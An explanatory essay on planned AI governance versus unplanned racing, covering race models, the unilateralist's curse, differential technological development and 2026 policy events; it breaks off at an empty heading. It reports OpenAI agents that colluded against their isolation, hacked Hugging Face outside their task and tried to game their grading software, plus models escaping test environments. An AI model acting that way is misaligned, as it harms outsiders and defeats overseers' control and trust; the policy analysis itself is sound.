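# Planned Governance of Advanced AI Risk Compared with Unplanned Development

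## What planned governance and unplanned development mean

Planned governance of artificial intelligence (AI) means that laboratories or states deliberately coordinate, sometimes through treaties, on which AI systems to build, when, and with what safeguards. In unplanned development, separate actors make their own decisions, and no one is responsible for the overall direction and speed that result. Advocates of planned governance hold that humanity's prospects depend more on anticipating the dangers of AI than on letting competition determine how it develops. Critics reply that nobody knows enough to plan for machines that do not yet exist, or that the power to control AI would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

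Much of the argument depends on how capable AI might become. Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work, including AI research, so that it could take over the job of building its successors. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, uses different thresholds. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the median person's performance on a very broad set of cognitive tasks, and reserves "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms thousands of human experts working for years. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In federal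 documents, the term could therefore refer to AI of any ability, including a spam filter.

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a civilisation, through misuse, accident or loss of control. An existential risk, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classes a world war fought with conventional weapons as global and horrible but "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes to show why recovery matters. The outcomes are peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a larger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, but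 Parfit disagreed, because only the second war would end a history that might otherwise continue for another billion years.

Existential catastrophes include more than extinction. Bostrom's 2013 list also has permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes near the limits of what technology could do, and two kinds of case in which humanity does come near them but the result is irreparably bad or is later ruined. A world regime that froze technology forever would therefore count as an existential catastrophe. Philosophers have not settled the definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, writes that it is not completely clear what the notion amounts to, and asks, among other things, whether to define the loss in terms of potential or expected value.

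The stagnation clause matters a good deal to transhumanists, who believe people should be free to use technology to overcome ageing and other biological limits. They have reason to fear that AI policy could lead either to a disaster or to a future without that technology.

### AI at the end of 2026

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory, observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models went from barely producing one sensible line of code to writing most of the software at the big AI companies. Genewein and colleagues list some of what the best systems have done since. In mathematics, AI has proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can blow up in finite time. It has also produced a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. AI systems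 moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and attackers can use the same skill to find holes to exploit. Such work is expensive now, but Genewein and colleagues cautiously estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years.

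### Where the debate came from

The argument about governing such systems began long before the systems existed. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom's 2002 paper included machine intelligence in a general theory of risk. It appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, the scholarly journal of an association Bostrom had co-founded.

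Bostrom tried to rank a long list of sudden disasters by how likely they were to cause extinction. He put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. His case for planning rested on features that most of these risks shared. Trial and error doesn't work when the first error could cause extinction. Protection from extinction is also a global public good that benefits even those who pay nothing for it, so there ought to be some way of sharing the cost. And banning a dangerous technology in most countries might add little safety if a few less scrupulous ones developed it anyway. Bostrom still wanted superintelligence early, because he thought humanity would have to face its dangers at some point and that it could help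 with the other risks, especially nanotechnology.

By 2026 some of the people building advanced AI were arguing for restraint. In July employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capability grows, without necessarily stopping it. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, argued that people "must coordinate to slow down the race" to survive, and likened the coming intelligence explosion to an uncontrolled nuclear chain reaction. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduced a statement of support from Anthropic, whose chief executive and several co-founders had signed the letter.

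In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the software grading their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

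### Degrees of planning

Laboratories do plan, some in detail. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with roughly an employee's access, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed training. In late September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as did OpenAI's president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, an internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure someone fixes the faults.

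Each of those layers belongs to a single company and covers only that company's models. No auditor reports on how fast the six are moving together, and no committee can decide that their combined pace is too high. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, which is a first step toward collective action, but nobody at those meetings is responsible for development as a whole. This gap makes development unplanned, and it can persist however conscientious each laboratory becomes.

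Arrangements for closing the gap run from very weak to very strong. At the weak end, developers don't coordinate at all. Policies that a company adopts for itself, like Anthropic's evaluators, are stronger, but the company can drop them. Joint promises such as the accord go a little further. The accord added no new regulatory requirements; Trump called it "morally binding" and said the firms should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the accord as formalised self-regulation.

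National law is the first arrangement in this range that can bind a company against its will. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines what an American law might contain: compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most capable systems. Such a law would apply only within the country. Amodei's September plan therefore adds coordination among companies in democratic countries, some of it legally difficult without government help, and then agreements with authoritarian governments, whose compliance would be hard to check. The United States and China have so far taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents.

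An international halt that states enforce on one another is at the strong end of planned governance. Bostrom described something similar in 2002, using nanotechnology as the example. Most nations would accept temporary limits on the use of the technology and thorough monitoring. Those that refused would face persuasion, then pressure, and as a last resort force, including a preemptive strike on a sovereign country. He added that the force should be no greater than necessary, that the people of the attacked country might be due compensation, and that the limits need not amount to a ban. A halt to AI development would forbid more, and it would raise the same question of what to do about a country that refused.

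Amodei opposes any halt to AI development. He considers a halt infeasible, and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would forgo great benefits. He and someone who wants an enforced halt both advocate planned governance, but an objection that defeats one of their proposals may not affect the other. For example, the danger of bombing a data centre seems to be no argument against a law on audits.

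### Three claims that people run together

The case for planned governance contains at least three separate claims:

1. The planning claim: a well-planned transition to advanced AI would go better than an unplanned one.
2. The priority claim: extra effort on governance is worth more than extra effort on speed, or on other causes.
3. The competence claim: real governments and companies would govern well enough to do good.

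The planning claim could be false, even though the words "well-planned" can make it look true by definition. It would be false if the danger were a fixed property of the technology that planning could not change. Amodei rejects that view. He argues that whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs and how the developer tests them, and that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how carefully they train it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. The claim would also be false if planners gained time but had no use for it. Amodei says this was the problem with proposals for a pause in 2023, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can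 now learn enough from current models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He knows these systems well and also has a commercial interest in them. Researchers could test the planning claim with technical and historical evidence on whether safety methods improve when researchers have more time, whether careful developers have fewer incidents than hasty ones, and how other dangerous technologies fared with and without coordination.

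The priority claim compares one use of effort with another, and its best-known support is a calculation in Bostrom's 2013 paper. If the Earth can sustain a billion people for another billion years, and each life lasts about a century, there could be at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the probability of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, gives an expected gain of 10⁸ lives, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. This result depends on the impersonal view, on which all possible future lives count in judging a choice. On a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who exist now, most of the 10¹⁶ lives do not count.

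Even if a reader accepts the moral premise, the calculation shows only how valuable a reduction in risk would be, not whether another year of work on governance would produce one. It also doesn't decide between governance and speed, because speed might reduce existential risk too, which was Bostrom's own reason in 2002 for wanting superintelligence early. The priority claim needs an estimate of how much one more researcher or one more million dollars would change, both in governance and in the alternatives. Neglect used to support the claim. Bostrom complained in 2002 that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks, and in a field that empty a little extra work could plausibly have a large effect. That argument has probably weakened for AI now that heads of companies and a president are signing documents on the subject, though attention from powerful people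 is not the same as good research.

The evidence for the competence claim comes from how actual institutions behave, and so far it is mixed. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments. But Basu recounts that on the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts most of what the planning claim depends on, and calls a race between a handful of unencumbered companies a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. But he does not trust the industry to regulate itself, and he points out that the man proposing to slow the race runs the company that is winning it and is about to sell shares to the public.

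Karpf looks to regulation instead, so the question becomes whether governments, rather than companies, are competent. Amodei also wants legislation, but he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. A legislature that slow might still manage a rule on audits, which can stay roughly the same while the models change. Setting a speed limit for AI research would be much harder, because the legislature would have to revise it as the research accelerates.

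## How unplanned development produces risks that nobody chose

Developers who all want a good outcome can still produce a bad one. In a race, a developer that takes more care may lose its lead. A developer may also take risks that fall mostly on other people. And when any one of many developers can release a dangerous system, the least worried developer decides whether it is released. These mechanisms often operate together, but an arrangement that stops one may not stop the others.

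### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of the race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

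A team that wins with a safe AI gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. A team that loses to a rival with a safe AI gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity could reasonably be high if the winner would gain lasting power over everyone else.

Suppose every team can see every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − D. If it overtakes, its payoff is just under s − D, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster. If it stays behind, its payoff is s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the runner-up values that success at 1 − e. The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than D/e.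 The highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If the leader then raised its safety to 0.5, the runner-up could get a payoff of almost 0.3 by overtaking or 0.25 by staying behind. The runner-up would cut its precautions and win, and the resulting AI would be less safe than if the leader had stayed at 0.4.

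Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because it shrinks the leader's lead. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, so the average gap between the top two of n teams is µ/(n + 1). If µ and enmity are both 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Raising µ lowers the risk because winning then depends more on skill and less on skipping precautions.

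More information can also make the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same settings, the chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. It rises to 67% when each team knows only its own capability or when both capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble on safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on it. Extra teams sometimes make a disaster less likely. This happens when each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for a lot, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

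The percentages depend on arbitrary settings, so the direction of each effect is more informative than its size. In practice, people measure a lead in months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader stopped, the rival would need about a year to catch up. Such a lead leaves some room for precautions, but less if the leader dreads its rival's victory.

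### Harm to people outside the laboratory

An external cost is harm that a decision causes to people who had no part in making it. A laboratory that runs a dangerous test gets all of the results but bears only part of the danger. Even without rivals, it therefore has reason to run more such tests, or to guard them less carefully, than it would if it bore all of the danger.

The OpenAI agents that alarmed Amodei had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills on exercises, some of which turned out to be impossible. The independent evaluator METR investigated with help from Redwood Research, another safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had managed to communicate with each other, though OpenAI had meant to keep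 them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack, some after noting in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scoring of the exercises worked, so that they could trick it.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had reached any of OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents. The agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The damage could have been much worse, but Hugging Face and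 its customers had not agreed to take part in the experiment.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that the danger to the public makes the company a "public nuisance" under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable". According to Xinhua, the state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

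A lawsuit like this could make the company bear some of the external cost. California is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, though it might count them differently. The court orders and lost profits could be a stronger deterrent. But liability works best for harms a company can afford to pay for. No company could compensate a whole civilisation, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

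A planned programme could have suffered the same accident. It would also need to test how well its models can hack, and its staff could set impossible exercises by mistake, isolate the agents badly and miss the early signs. METR studied how the agents behaved, not whether competition had hurried the people running the tests. The break-in is therefore good evidence that AI development can harm outsiders, but weak evidence that racing makes laboratories careless. A shared duty to report every loss of control might have helped other laboratories learn from the earlier incidents, but a secret government programme might have disclosed even fewer than 27 incidents.

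### One actor is enough

In a hypothetical case, ten laboratories could each release a system that would do more harm than good. All ten want what is best for the world and study the question honestly, but each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty laboratories it would be 64%. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even without greed or rivalry, whenever any member of a group can act alone and the others can't undo the result.

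The 40% figure depends on the laboratories making their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same test, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance of a release would fall to 5%. Real laboratories share some evidence and assumptions, so the true figure probably lies in between. A laboratory that knows about the curse can also correct for it. If nine equally well-informed laboratories have decided against a release, the tenth has reason to doubt its own judgement.

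Joint decisions can greatly reduce this risk. If at least six of the ten laboratories had to approve a release, the chance of a wrong release would fall to about one in 360,000, again assuming independent mistakes. But a rule that lets any one laboratory veto a release can block beneficial systems. If each laboratory has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to such a system, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them blocks it. People who hope that AI will cure diseases have good reason to worry about a badly designed veto.

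Rivalry makes the curse worse. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each choose how loosely to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and help its owner win, but the loosest choice determines the risk of catastrophe for everyone. A player that is stricter than the loosest one therefore lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, where no player gains by changing its own choice, all players choose the same level of restriction, and the player most eager to win determines how strict that level can be. A safer equilibrium may exist, but if everyone else has dropped all restrictions, a player always does best by dropping them too.

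Polborn begins with a case from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would not proceed if the chance were more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work went on. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy", since the real danger was that the physicists had chosen the wrong model. The project was carefully planned, yet a few people in one country accepted the risk on behalf of everyone, so planning within one country is not enough to remove the unilateralist's curse when the danger is global.

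### What the 2026 models add

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety, and AGI becomes more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives. In Polborn's 2025 model, by contrast, two rivals are the worst case, at least when winning matters much less to them than avoiding catastrophe, because in a larger field a small loosening of restrictions is less likely to decide who wins. Restrictions in that model only reduce a firm's competitive strength, whereas safety in the 2026 model uses money and staff that the firm could have devoted to speed. The case for merging laboratories therefore depends partly on whether safety takes resources away from speed or only makes a laboratory less competitive.

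The 2026 model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). More resources per firm make AGI less likely to be catastrophic when the number of firms is below the critical number, but more likely when it is above. Limiting computing power could therefore increase the risk of catastrophe in an industry with only a few firms.

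Ethan Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may support regulation because common limits relieve the pressure on them to sacrifice safety. A company can have a selfish interest in a rule that is also good for everyone else, though Karpf's suspicion of a market leader that wants to slow the race is still reasonable.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster laboratories develop AI when they compete than when they follow a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff" period, from when AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, researching safety and making its models more capable. Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous systems arrive. In the main scenario, three racing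 laboratories finish the takeoff in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
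| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The difference comes from how much risk reduction a laboratory requires before it will delay for another month. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, on a scale where 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A racing laboratory accepts another month only if it lowers that hazard by at least 0.083. Impatience for profits accounts for 0.0025 of this, and another 0.005 arises because each laboratory ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to the other two. The remaining 0.075 comes from the fear of falling behind in the competition for customers. Under a common rule, all the laboratories slow down together and none falls behind, so a reduction of 0.0025 is enough to justify another month.

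Laboratories race as fast as they do both because speed helps them win the contest and because they don't count the full danger of their own research. If speed no longer helped a laboratory win, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If the contest continued but each laboratory counted the full danger of its research, the chance would fall to 33%.

These results are little guide to how likely a catastrophe is, because the 75% is an input. Gan took it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and then adjusted the strength of the contest until they chose to do so. With a starting figure of 25%, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69. If the starting figure is below about 12%, no strength of contest reproduces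 the assumed racing speed. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%, although Gan argues that the chance during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate. The common rule also maximises only the laboratories' joint payoff, leaving out both the customers who would wait longer for better AI and the harm to everyone else.

The model also assumes that safety research works. If safety researchers learned nothing useful, a slower takeoff would only expose the world to dangerous systems for longer, and even laboratories under a common rule would choose not to slow down. Gan acknowledges in a companion paper on risk ceilings that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

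In this model, voluntary restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule. If one of three laboratories cut its research share to 0.06%, the others would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. Requiring more safety work also has a limited effect. If all three had to devote 25% of their computing power to safety, up from 5%, they would undo part of the benefit by raising capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. This is a serious problem for policies that regulate safety but not speed.

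Sharing discoveries has opposite effects in the two race models. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, if all teams have the same capability and know it, no team has a lead, and none can take any precautions without falling behind. In Gan, if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. The results differ because Armstrong's equal teams can still win by cutting precautions, while Gan's laboratories can't get ahead when each advance reaches everyone at once. Real laboratories would probably fall somewhere in between, because they publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who also read what they publish.

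### Whether firms would be careful anyway

Critics of these models reply that firms have their own reasons to be safe. A disaster could bankrupt a company, customers dislike unreliable products, and an AI agent that ignores its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts much of this, arguing that for many kinds of accident, fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in safety, and that this investment is hard to separate from improving the product. If so, the assumption that precautions slow a team down is false for much everyday safety work.

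The same paper argues that AI companies neglect research on catastrophic tail risks (unlikely but enormous harms). It cites a growing number of reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers can reward a company for an assistant that doesn't delete their files, but they have much less reason to pay extra to slightly reduce a danger to strangers. The Hugging Face break-in fits this pattern. Forlini reports that the agents were part of an internal evaluation and ran without the same kind of safeguards as OpenAI's public products. Market pressure may have improved the products but done little for the research environment, where the accident began.

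Another objection is that the race may be easier to escape than it looks. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that when the danger is high enough, the race is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will. People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Let W be the value of winning, L the size of the loss from a catastrophe, and q the chance that building the AI causes one. If the other side holds back, building has an expected value of (1 − q)W − qL and holding back is worth 0, so holding back is better whenever q is greater than W/(W + L). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%.

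A stag hunt can also end in a race, because each side would still build if it expected the other to. The essay identifies verification and assurance as the hard part. Its model treats building as a single yes-or-no choice, whereas in Gan, laboratories choose how fast to go. Each would gain by going slightly faster than an agreed pace, because a small violation adds little danger and still improves its chance of winning. A promise not to build superintelligence at all may therefore be easier to keep than a promise to build it slowly.

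The stag hunt also depends on how much the people in charge want to win. A commenter on the essay observes that for an individual leader, building superintelligence soon could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. If that made the gain from winning as large as the loss from a catastrophe, the leader would prefer mutual restraint only when the risk of catastrophe was above 50%.

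## Changing which technologies arrive first

Competition affects the order in which technologies arrive as well as their speed. Companies tend to first finish what they can sell, and protection against its dangers may come later. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom proposed influencing that order directly by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". He called this strategy differential technological development.

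Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, because a little cheating does little damage, but a single breach of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could destroy humanity. Even if people can't stop a technology forever, they may still be able to influence when it arrives. He wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors to come before biological weapons.

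Suppose two inventions will exist by 2050: a cheap kit that anyone could use to make a pandemic virus, and a vaccine that works against all such viruses. While the kit exists without the vaccine, there is a 2% chance each year that somebody causes a catastrophe. If the kit arrives in 2040 and the vaccine in 2050, the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, compared with zero if the vaccine arrives first.

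Planners can reduce the risk without reversing the order. If funding brought the vaccine forward by five years and regulation delayed the kit by three, the gap would shrink to two years and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4%. Speeding up both inventions by five years would leave the gap at ten years. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the idea, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano making a similar point, that replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century more pleasant, but the same things would then have happened a hundred years sooner.

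Delaying both inventions by five years would also leave the gap between them at ten years, though the delay might be useful for other reasons. The essay *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* therefore distinguishes changing the order of technologies from delaying them, and both from developing them in smaller steps, which gives people more chances to notice a danger.

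The benefit of developing the protective technology first also depends on how well it works. If the vaccine only halved the annual chance of catastrophe, to 1%, the world would still face about a 10% chance of catastrophe in every decade after 2050, whichever invention came first.

### Whether anyone can change the order

Fatalists about technology hold that whatever can be built will be built, so trying to steer research is futile. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which *Differential technological development* quotes at length, has a careful version of this view called the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops.

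Bostrom replies that even if the conjecture is true, steering could still matter, because the conjecture doesn't specify dates and the effects of a technology depend on when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He also noticed that when a government proposes to cut scientists' funding, they object that the cut would be futile because the work will be done abroad anyway, but they almost never raise this objection when it proposes to increase their funding.

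Self-interest may explain the double standard. If a technology slightly benefits the country that builds it but does greater harm to everyone, a country that considers the harm inevitable may as well take the benefit. Bostrom imagines a scientist announcing that a device will soon destroy the world, and adding, "Fortunately, we got the grant to build it!" If every country reasons this way, they will together cause the harm they thought they couldn't prevent.

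The order in which technologies arrive doesn't seem to be completely fixed. Scientists often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, which suggests that inventions arrive when the groundwork is ready, and a stricter fatalist would conclude that their order is fixed too. But groundwork doesn't explain some long delays. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg recalls that Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s. Workshops of the time could probably have made the parts, yet nobody built most of the machine until 1991. Sandberg also sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the pandemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

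In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) argues that humanity will invent almost none of the possible technologies, because the number of possible designs grows exponentially. Sandberg accepts the arithmetic but replies that humanity can acquire every important capability without building every possible machine, just as a bomb-maker needs only one design that works. The case for changing the order in which technologies arrive is therefore easier to defend than the case that dangerous ones will never arrive. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project takes this position on superintelligence, which it believes people can't prevent but could delay until 2040.

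### Clean energy and edited embryos

Solar power is a good example of deliberate acceleration. Its supporters kept investing while it was too expensive to compete, at first because they worried that fossil fuels would run out, and later because of pollution and climate change. Sandberg reports that the price of a solar module falls by 20% each time the total number shipped doubles, so ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%. Cheaper modules sold faster, which brought the next doubling sooner. Early buyers therefore helped lower the price for later ones.

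Solar power was well suited to this approach. Engineers could keep improving a standard component, anyone could measure the result, and customers got the same electricity as they did from coal. AI safety has no comparable unit that gets cheaper with every sale. A safer AI system will also replace a dangerous one only if it does the same work about as well. Many customers want the abilities that make a system dangerous, such as acting for days without supervision.

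Timing also matters more for AI control than for clean energy. Clean energy became competitive long after fossil fuels had begun to warm the climate, but replacing a coal plant with it still prevents some harm. A method for controlling AI would be useless if it arrived after people had permanently lost control. Crash programmes can speed up development. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their technology forward by a decade or more. But each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget, and both grew out of arms races, which are a poor way to get protection built first.

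Human embryo editing is a case of restraint. Heritable editing makes changes to DNA that the resulting person can pass on to children. Project Syndicate's *Heritable Human Genome Editing Is Not Inevitable* recounts that the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had created the first gene-edited babies, and that he later received a three-year prison sentence.

Heritable editing did not become ordinary medicine after 2018, though a fatalist can cite He Jiankui as proof that somebody will always go ahead. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, still oppose any use of it for at least ten years. They argue that there is no medical need for it, that nobody has shown it to be safe, and that its ethics and governance remain unsettled. One risk is mosaicism, in which only some of a person's cells carry the edit. The restraint may not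 last. The Project Syndicate commentary complained that the consensus against heritable changes had collapsed and that experts were drawing up a roadmap for going ahead.

Sandberg compares many attempts to ban technologies, from margarine to blinding lasers, and finds that none was completely effective. Bans can work when the technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. Low demand probably explains much of the success of the ban on heritable editing, since most couples at risk of passing on a disease can screen their embryos instead. Sandberg gives the same explanation for the success of bans on human cloning. Scientists are also easier to restrain than criminals, because they usually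 work in the open and need funding and prestige. He Jiankui's breach endangered a few children rather than the whole world, so an imperfect ban was still worth having.

Advanced AI is hard to restrain because demand is enormous, many companies and states are developing it, and one breach might be enough for a catastrophe. The best prospect for restraint comes from the largest systems' need for huge data centres and advanced chips. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points to the Dutch company ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the machines that print such chips. The United States pressed ASML in 2018 to restrict sales to China, and a competitor might need well over a decade to catch up. Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of partial bans, which, like the locks on a house, are worth having even if they won't stop someone determined to get past them.

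*Why a research ban that seems extreme*, from If Anyone Builds It, guesses that outlawing the publication of new AI algorithms would deter 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, and would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. Even if the guess is right, controlling hardware becomes less useful over time, because a tiny team can often build a system that outperforms one that needed enormous resources a few years earlier. Restraint can therefore give protective work a head start only while dangerous AI remains expensive.

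### From one technology to a whole portfolio

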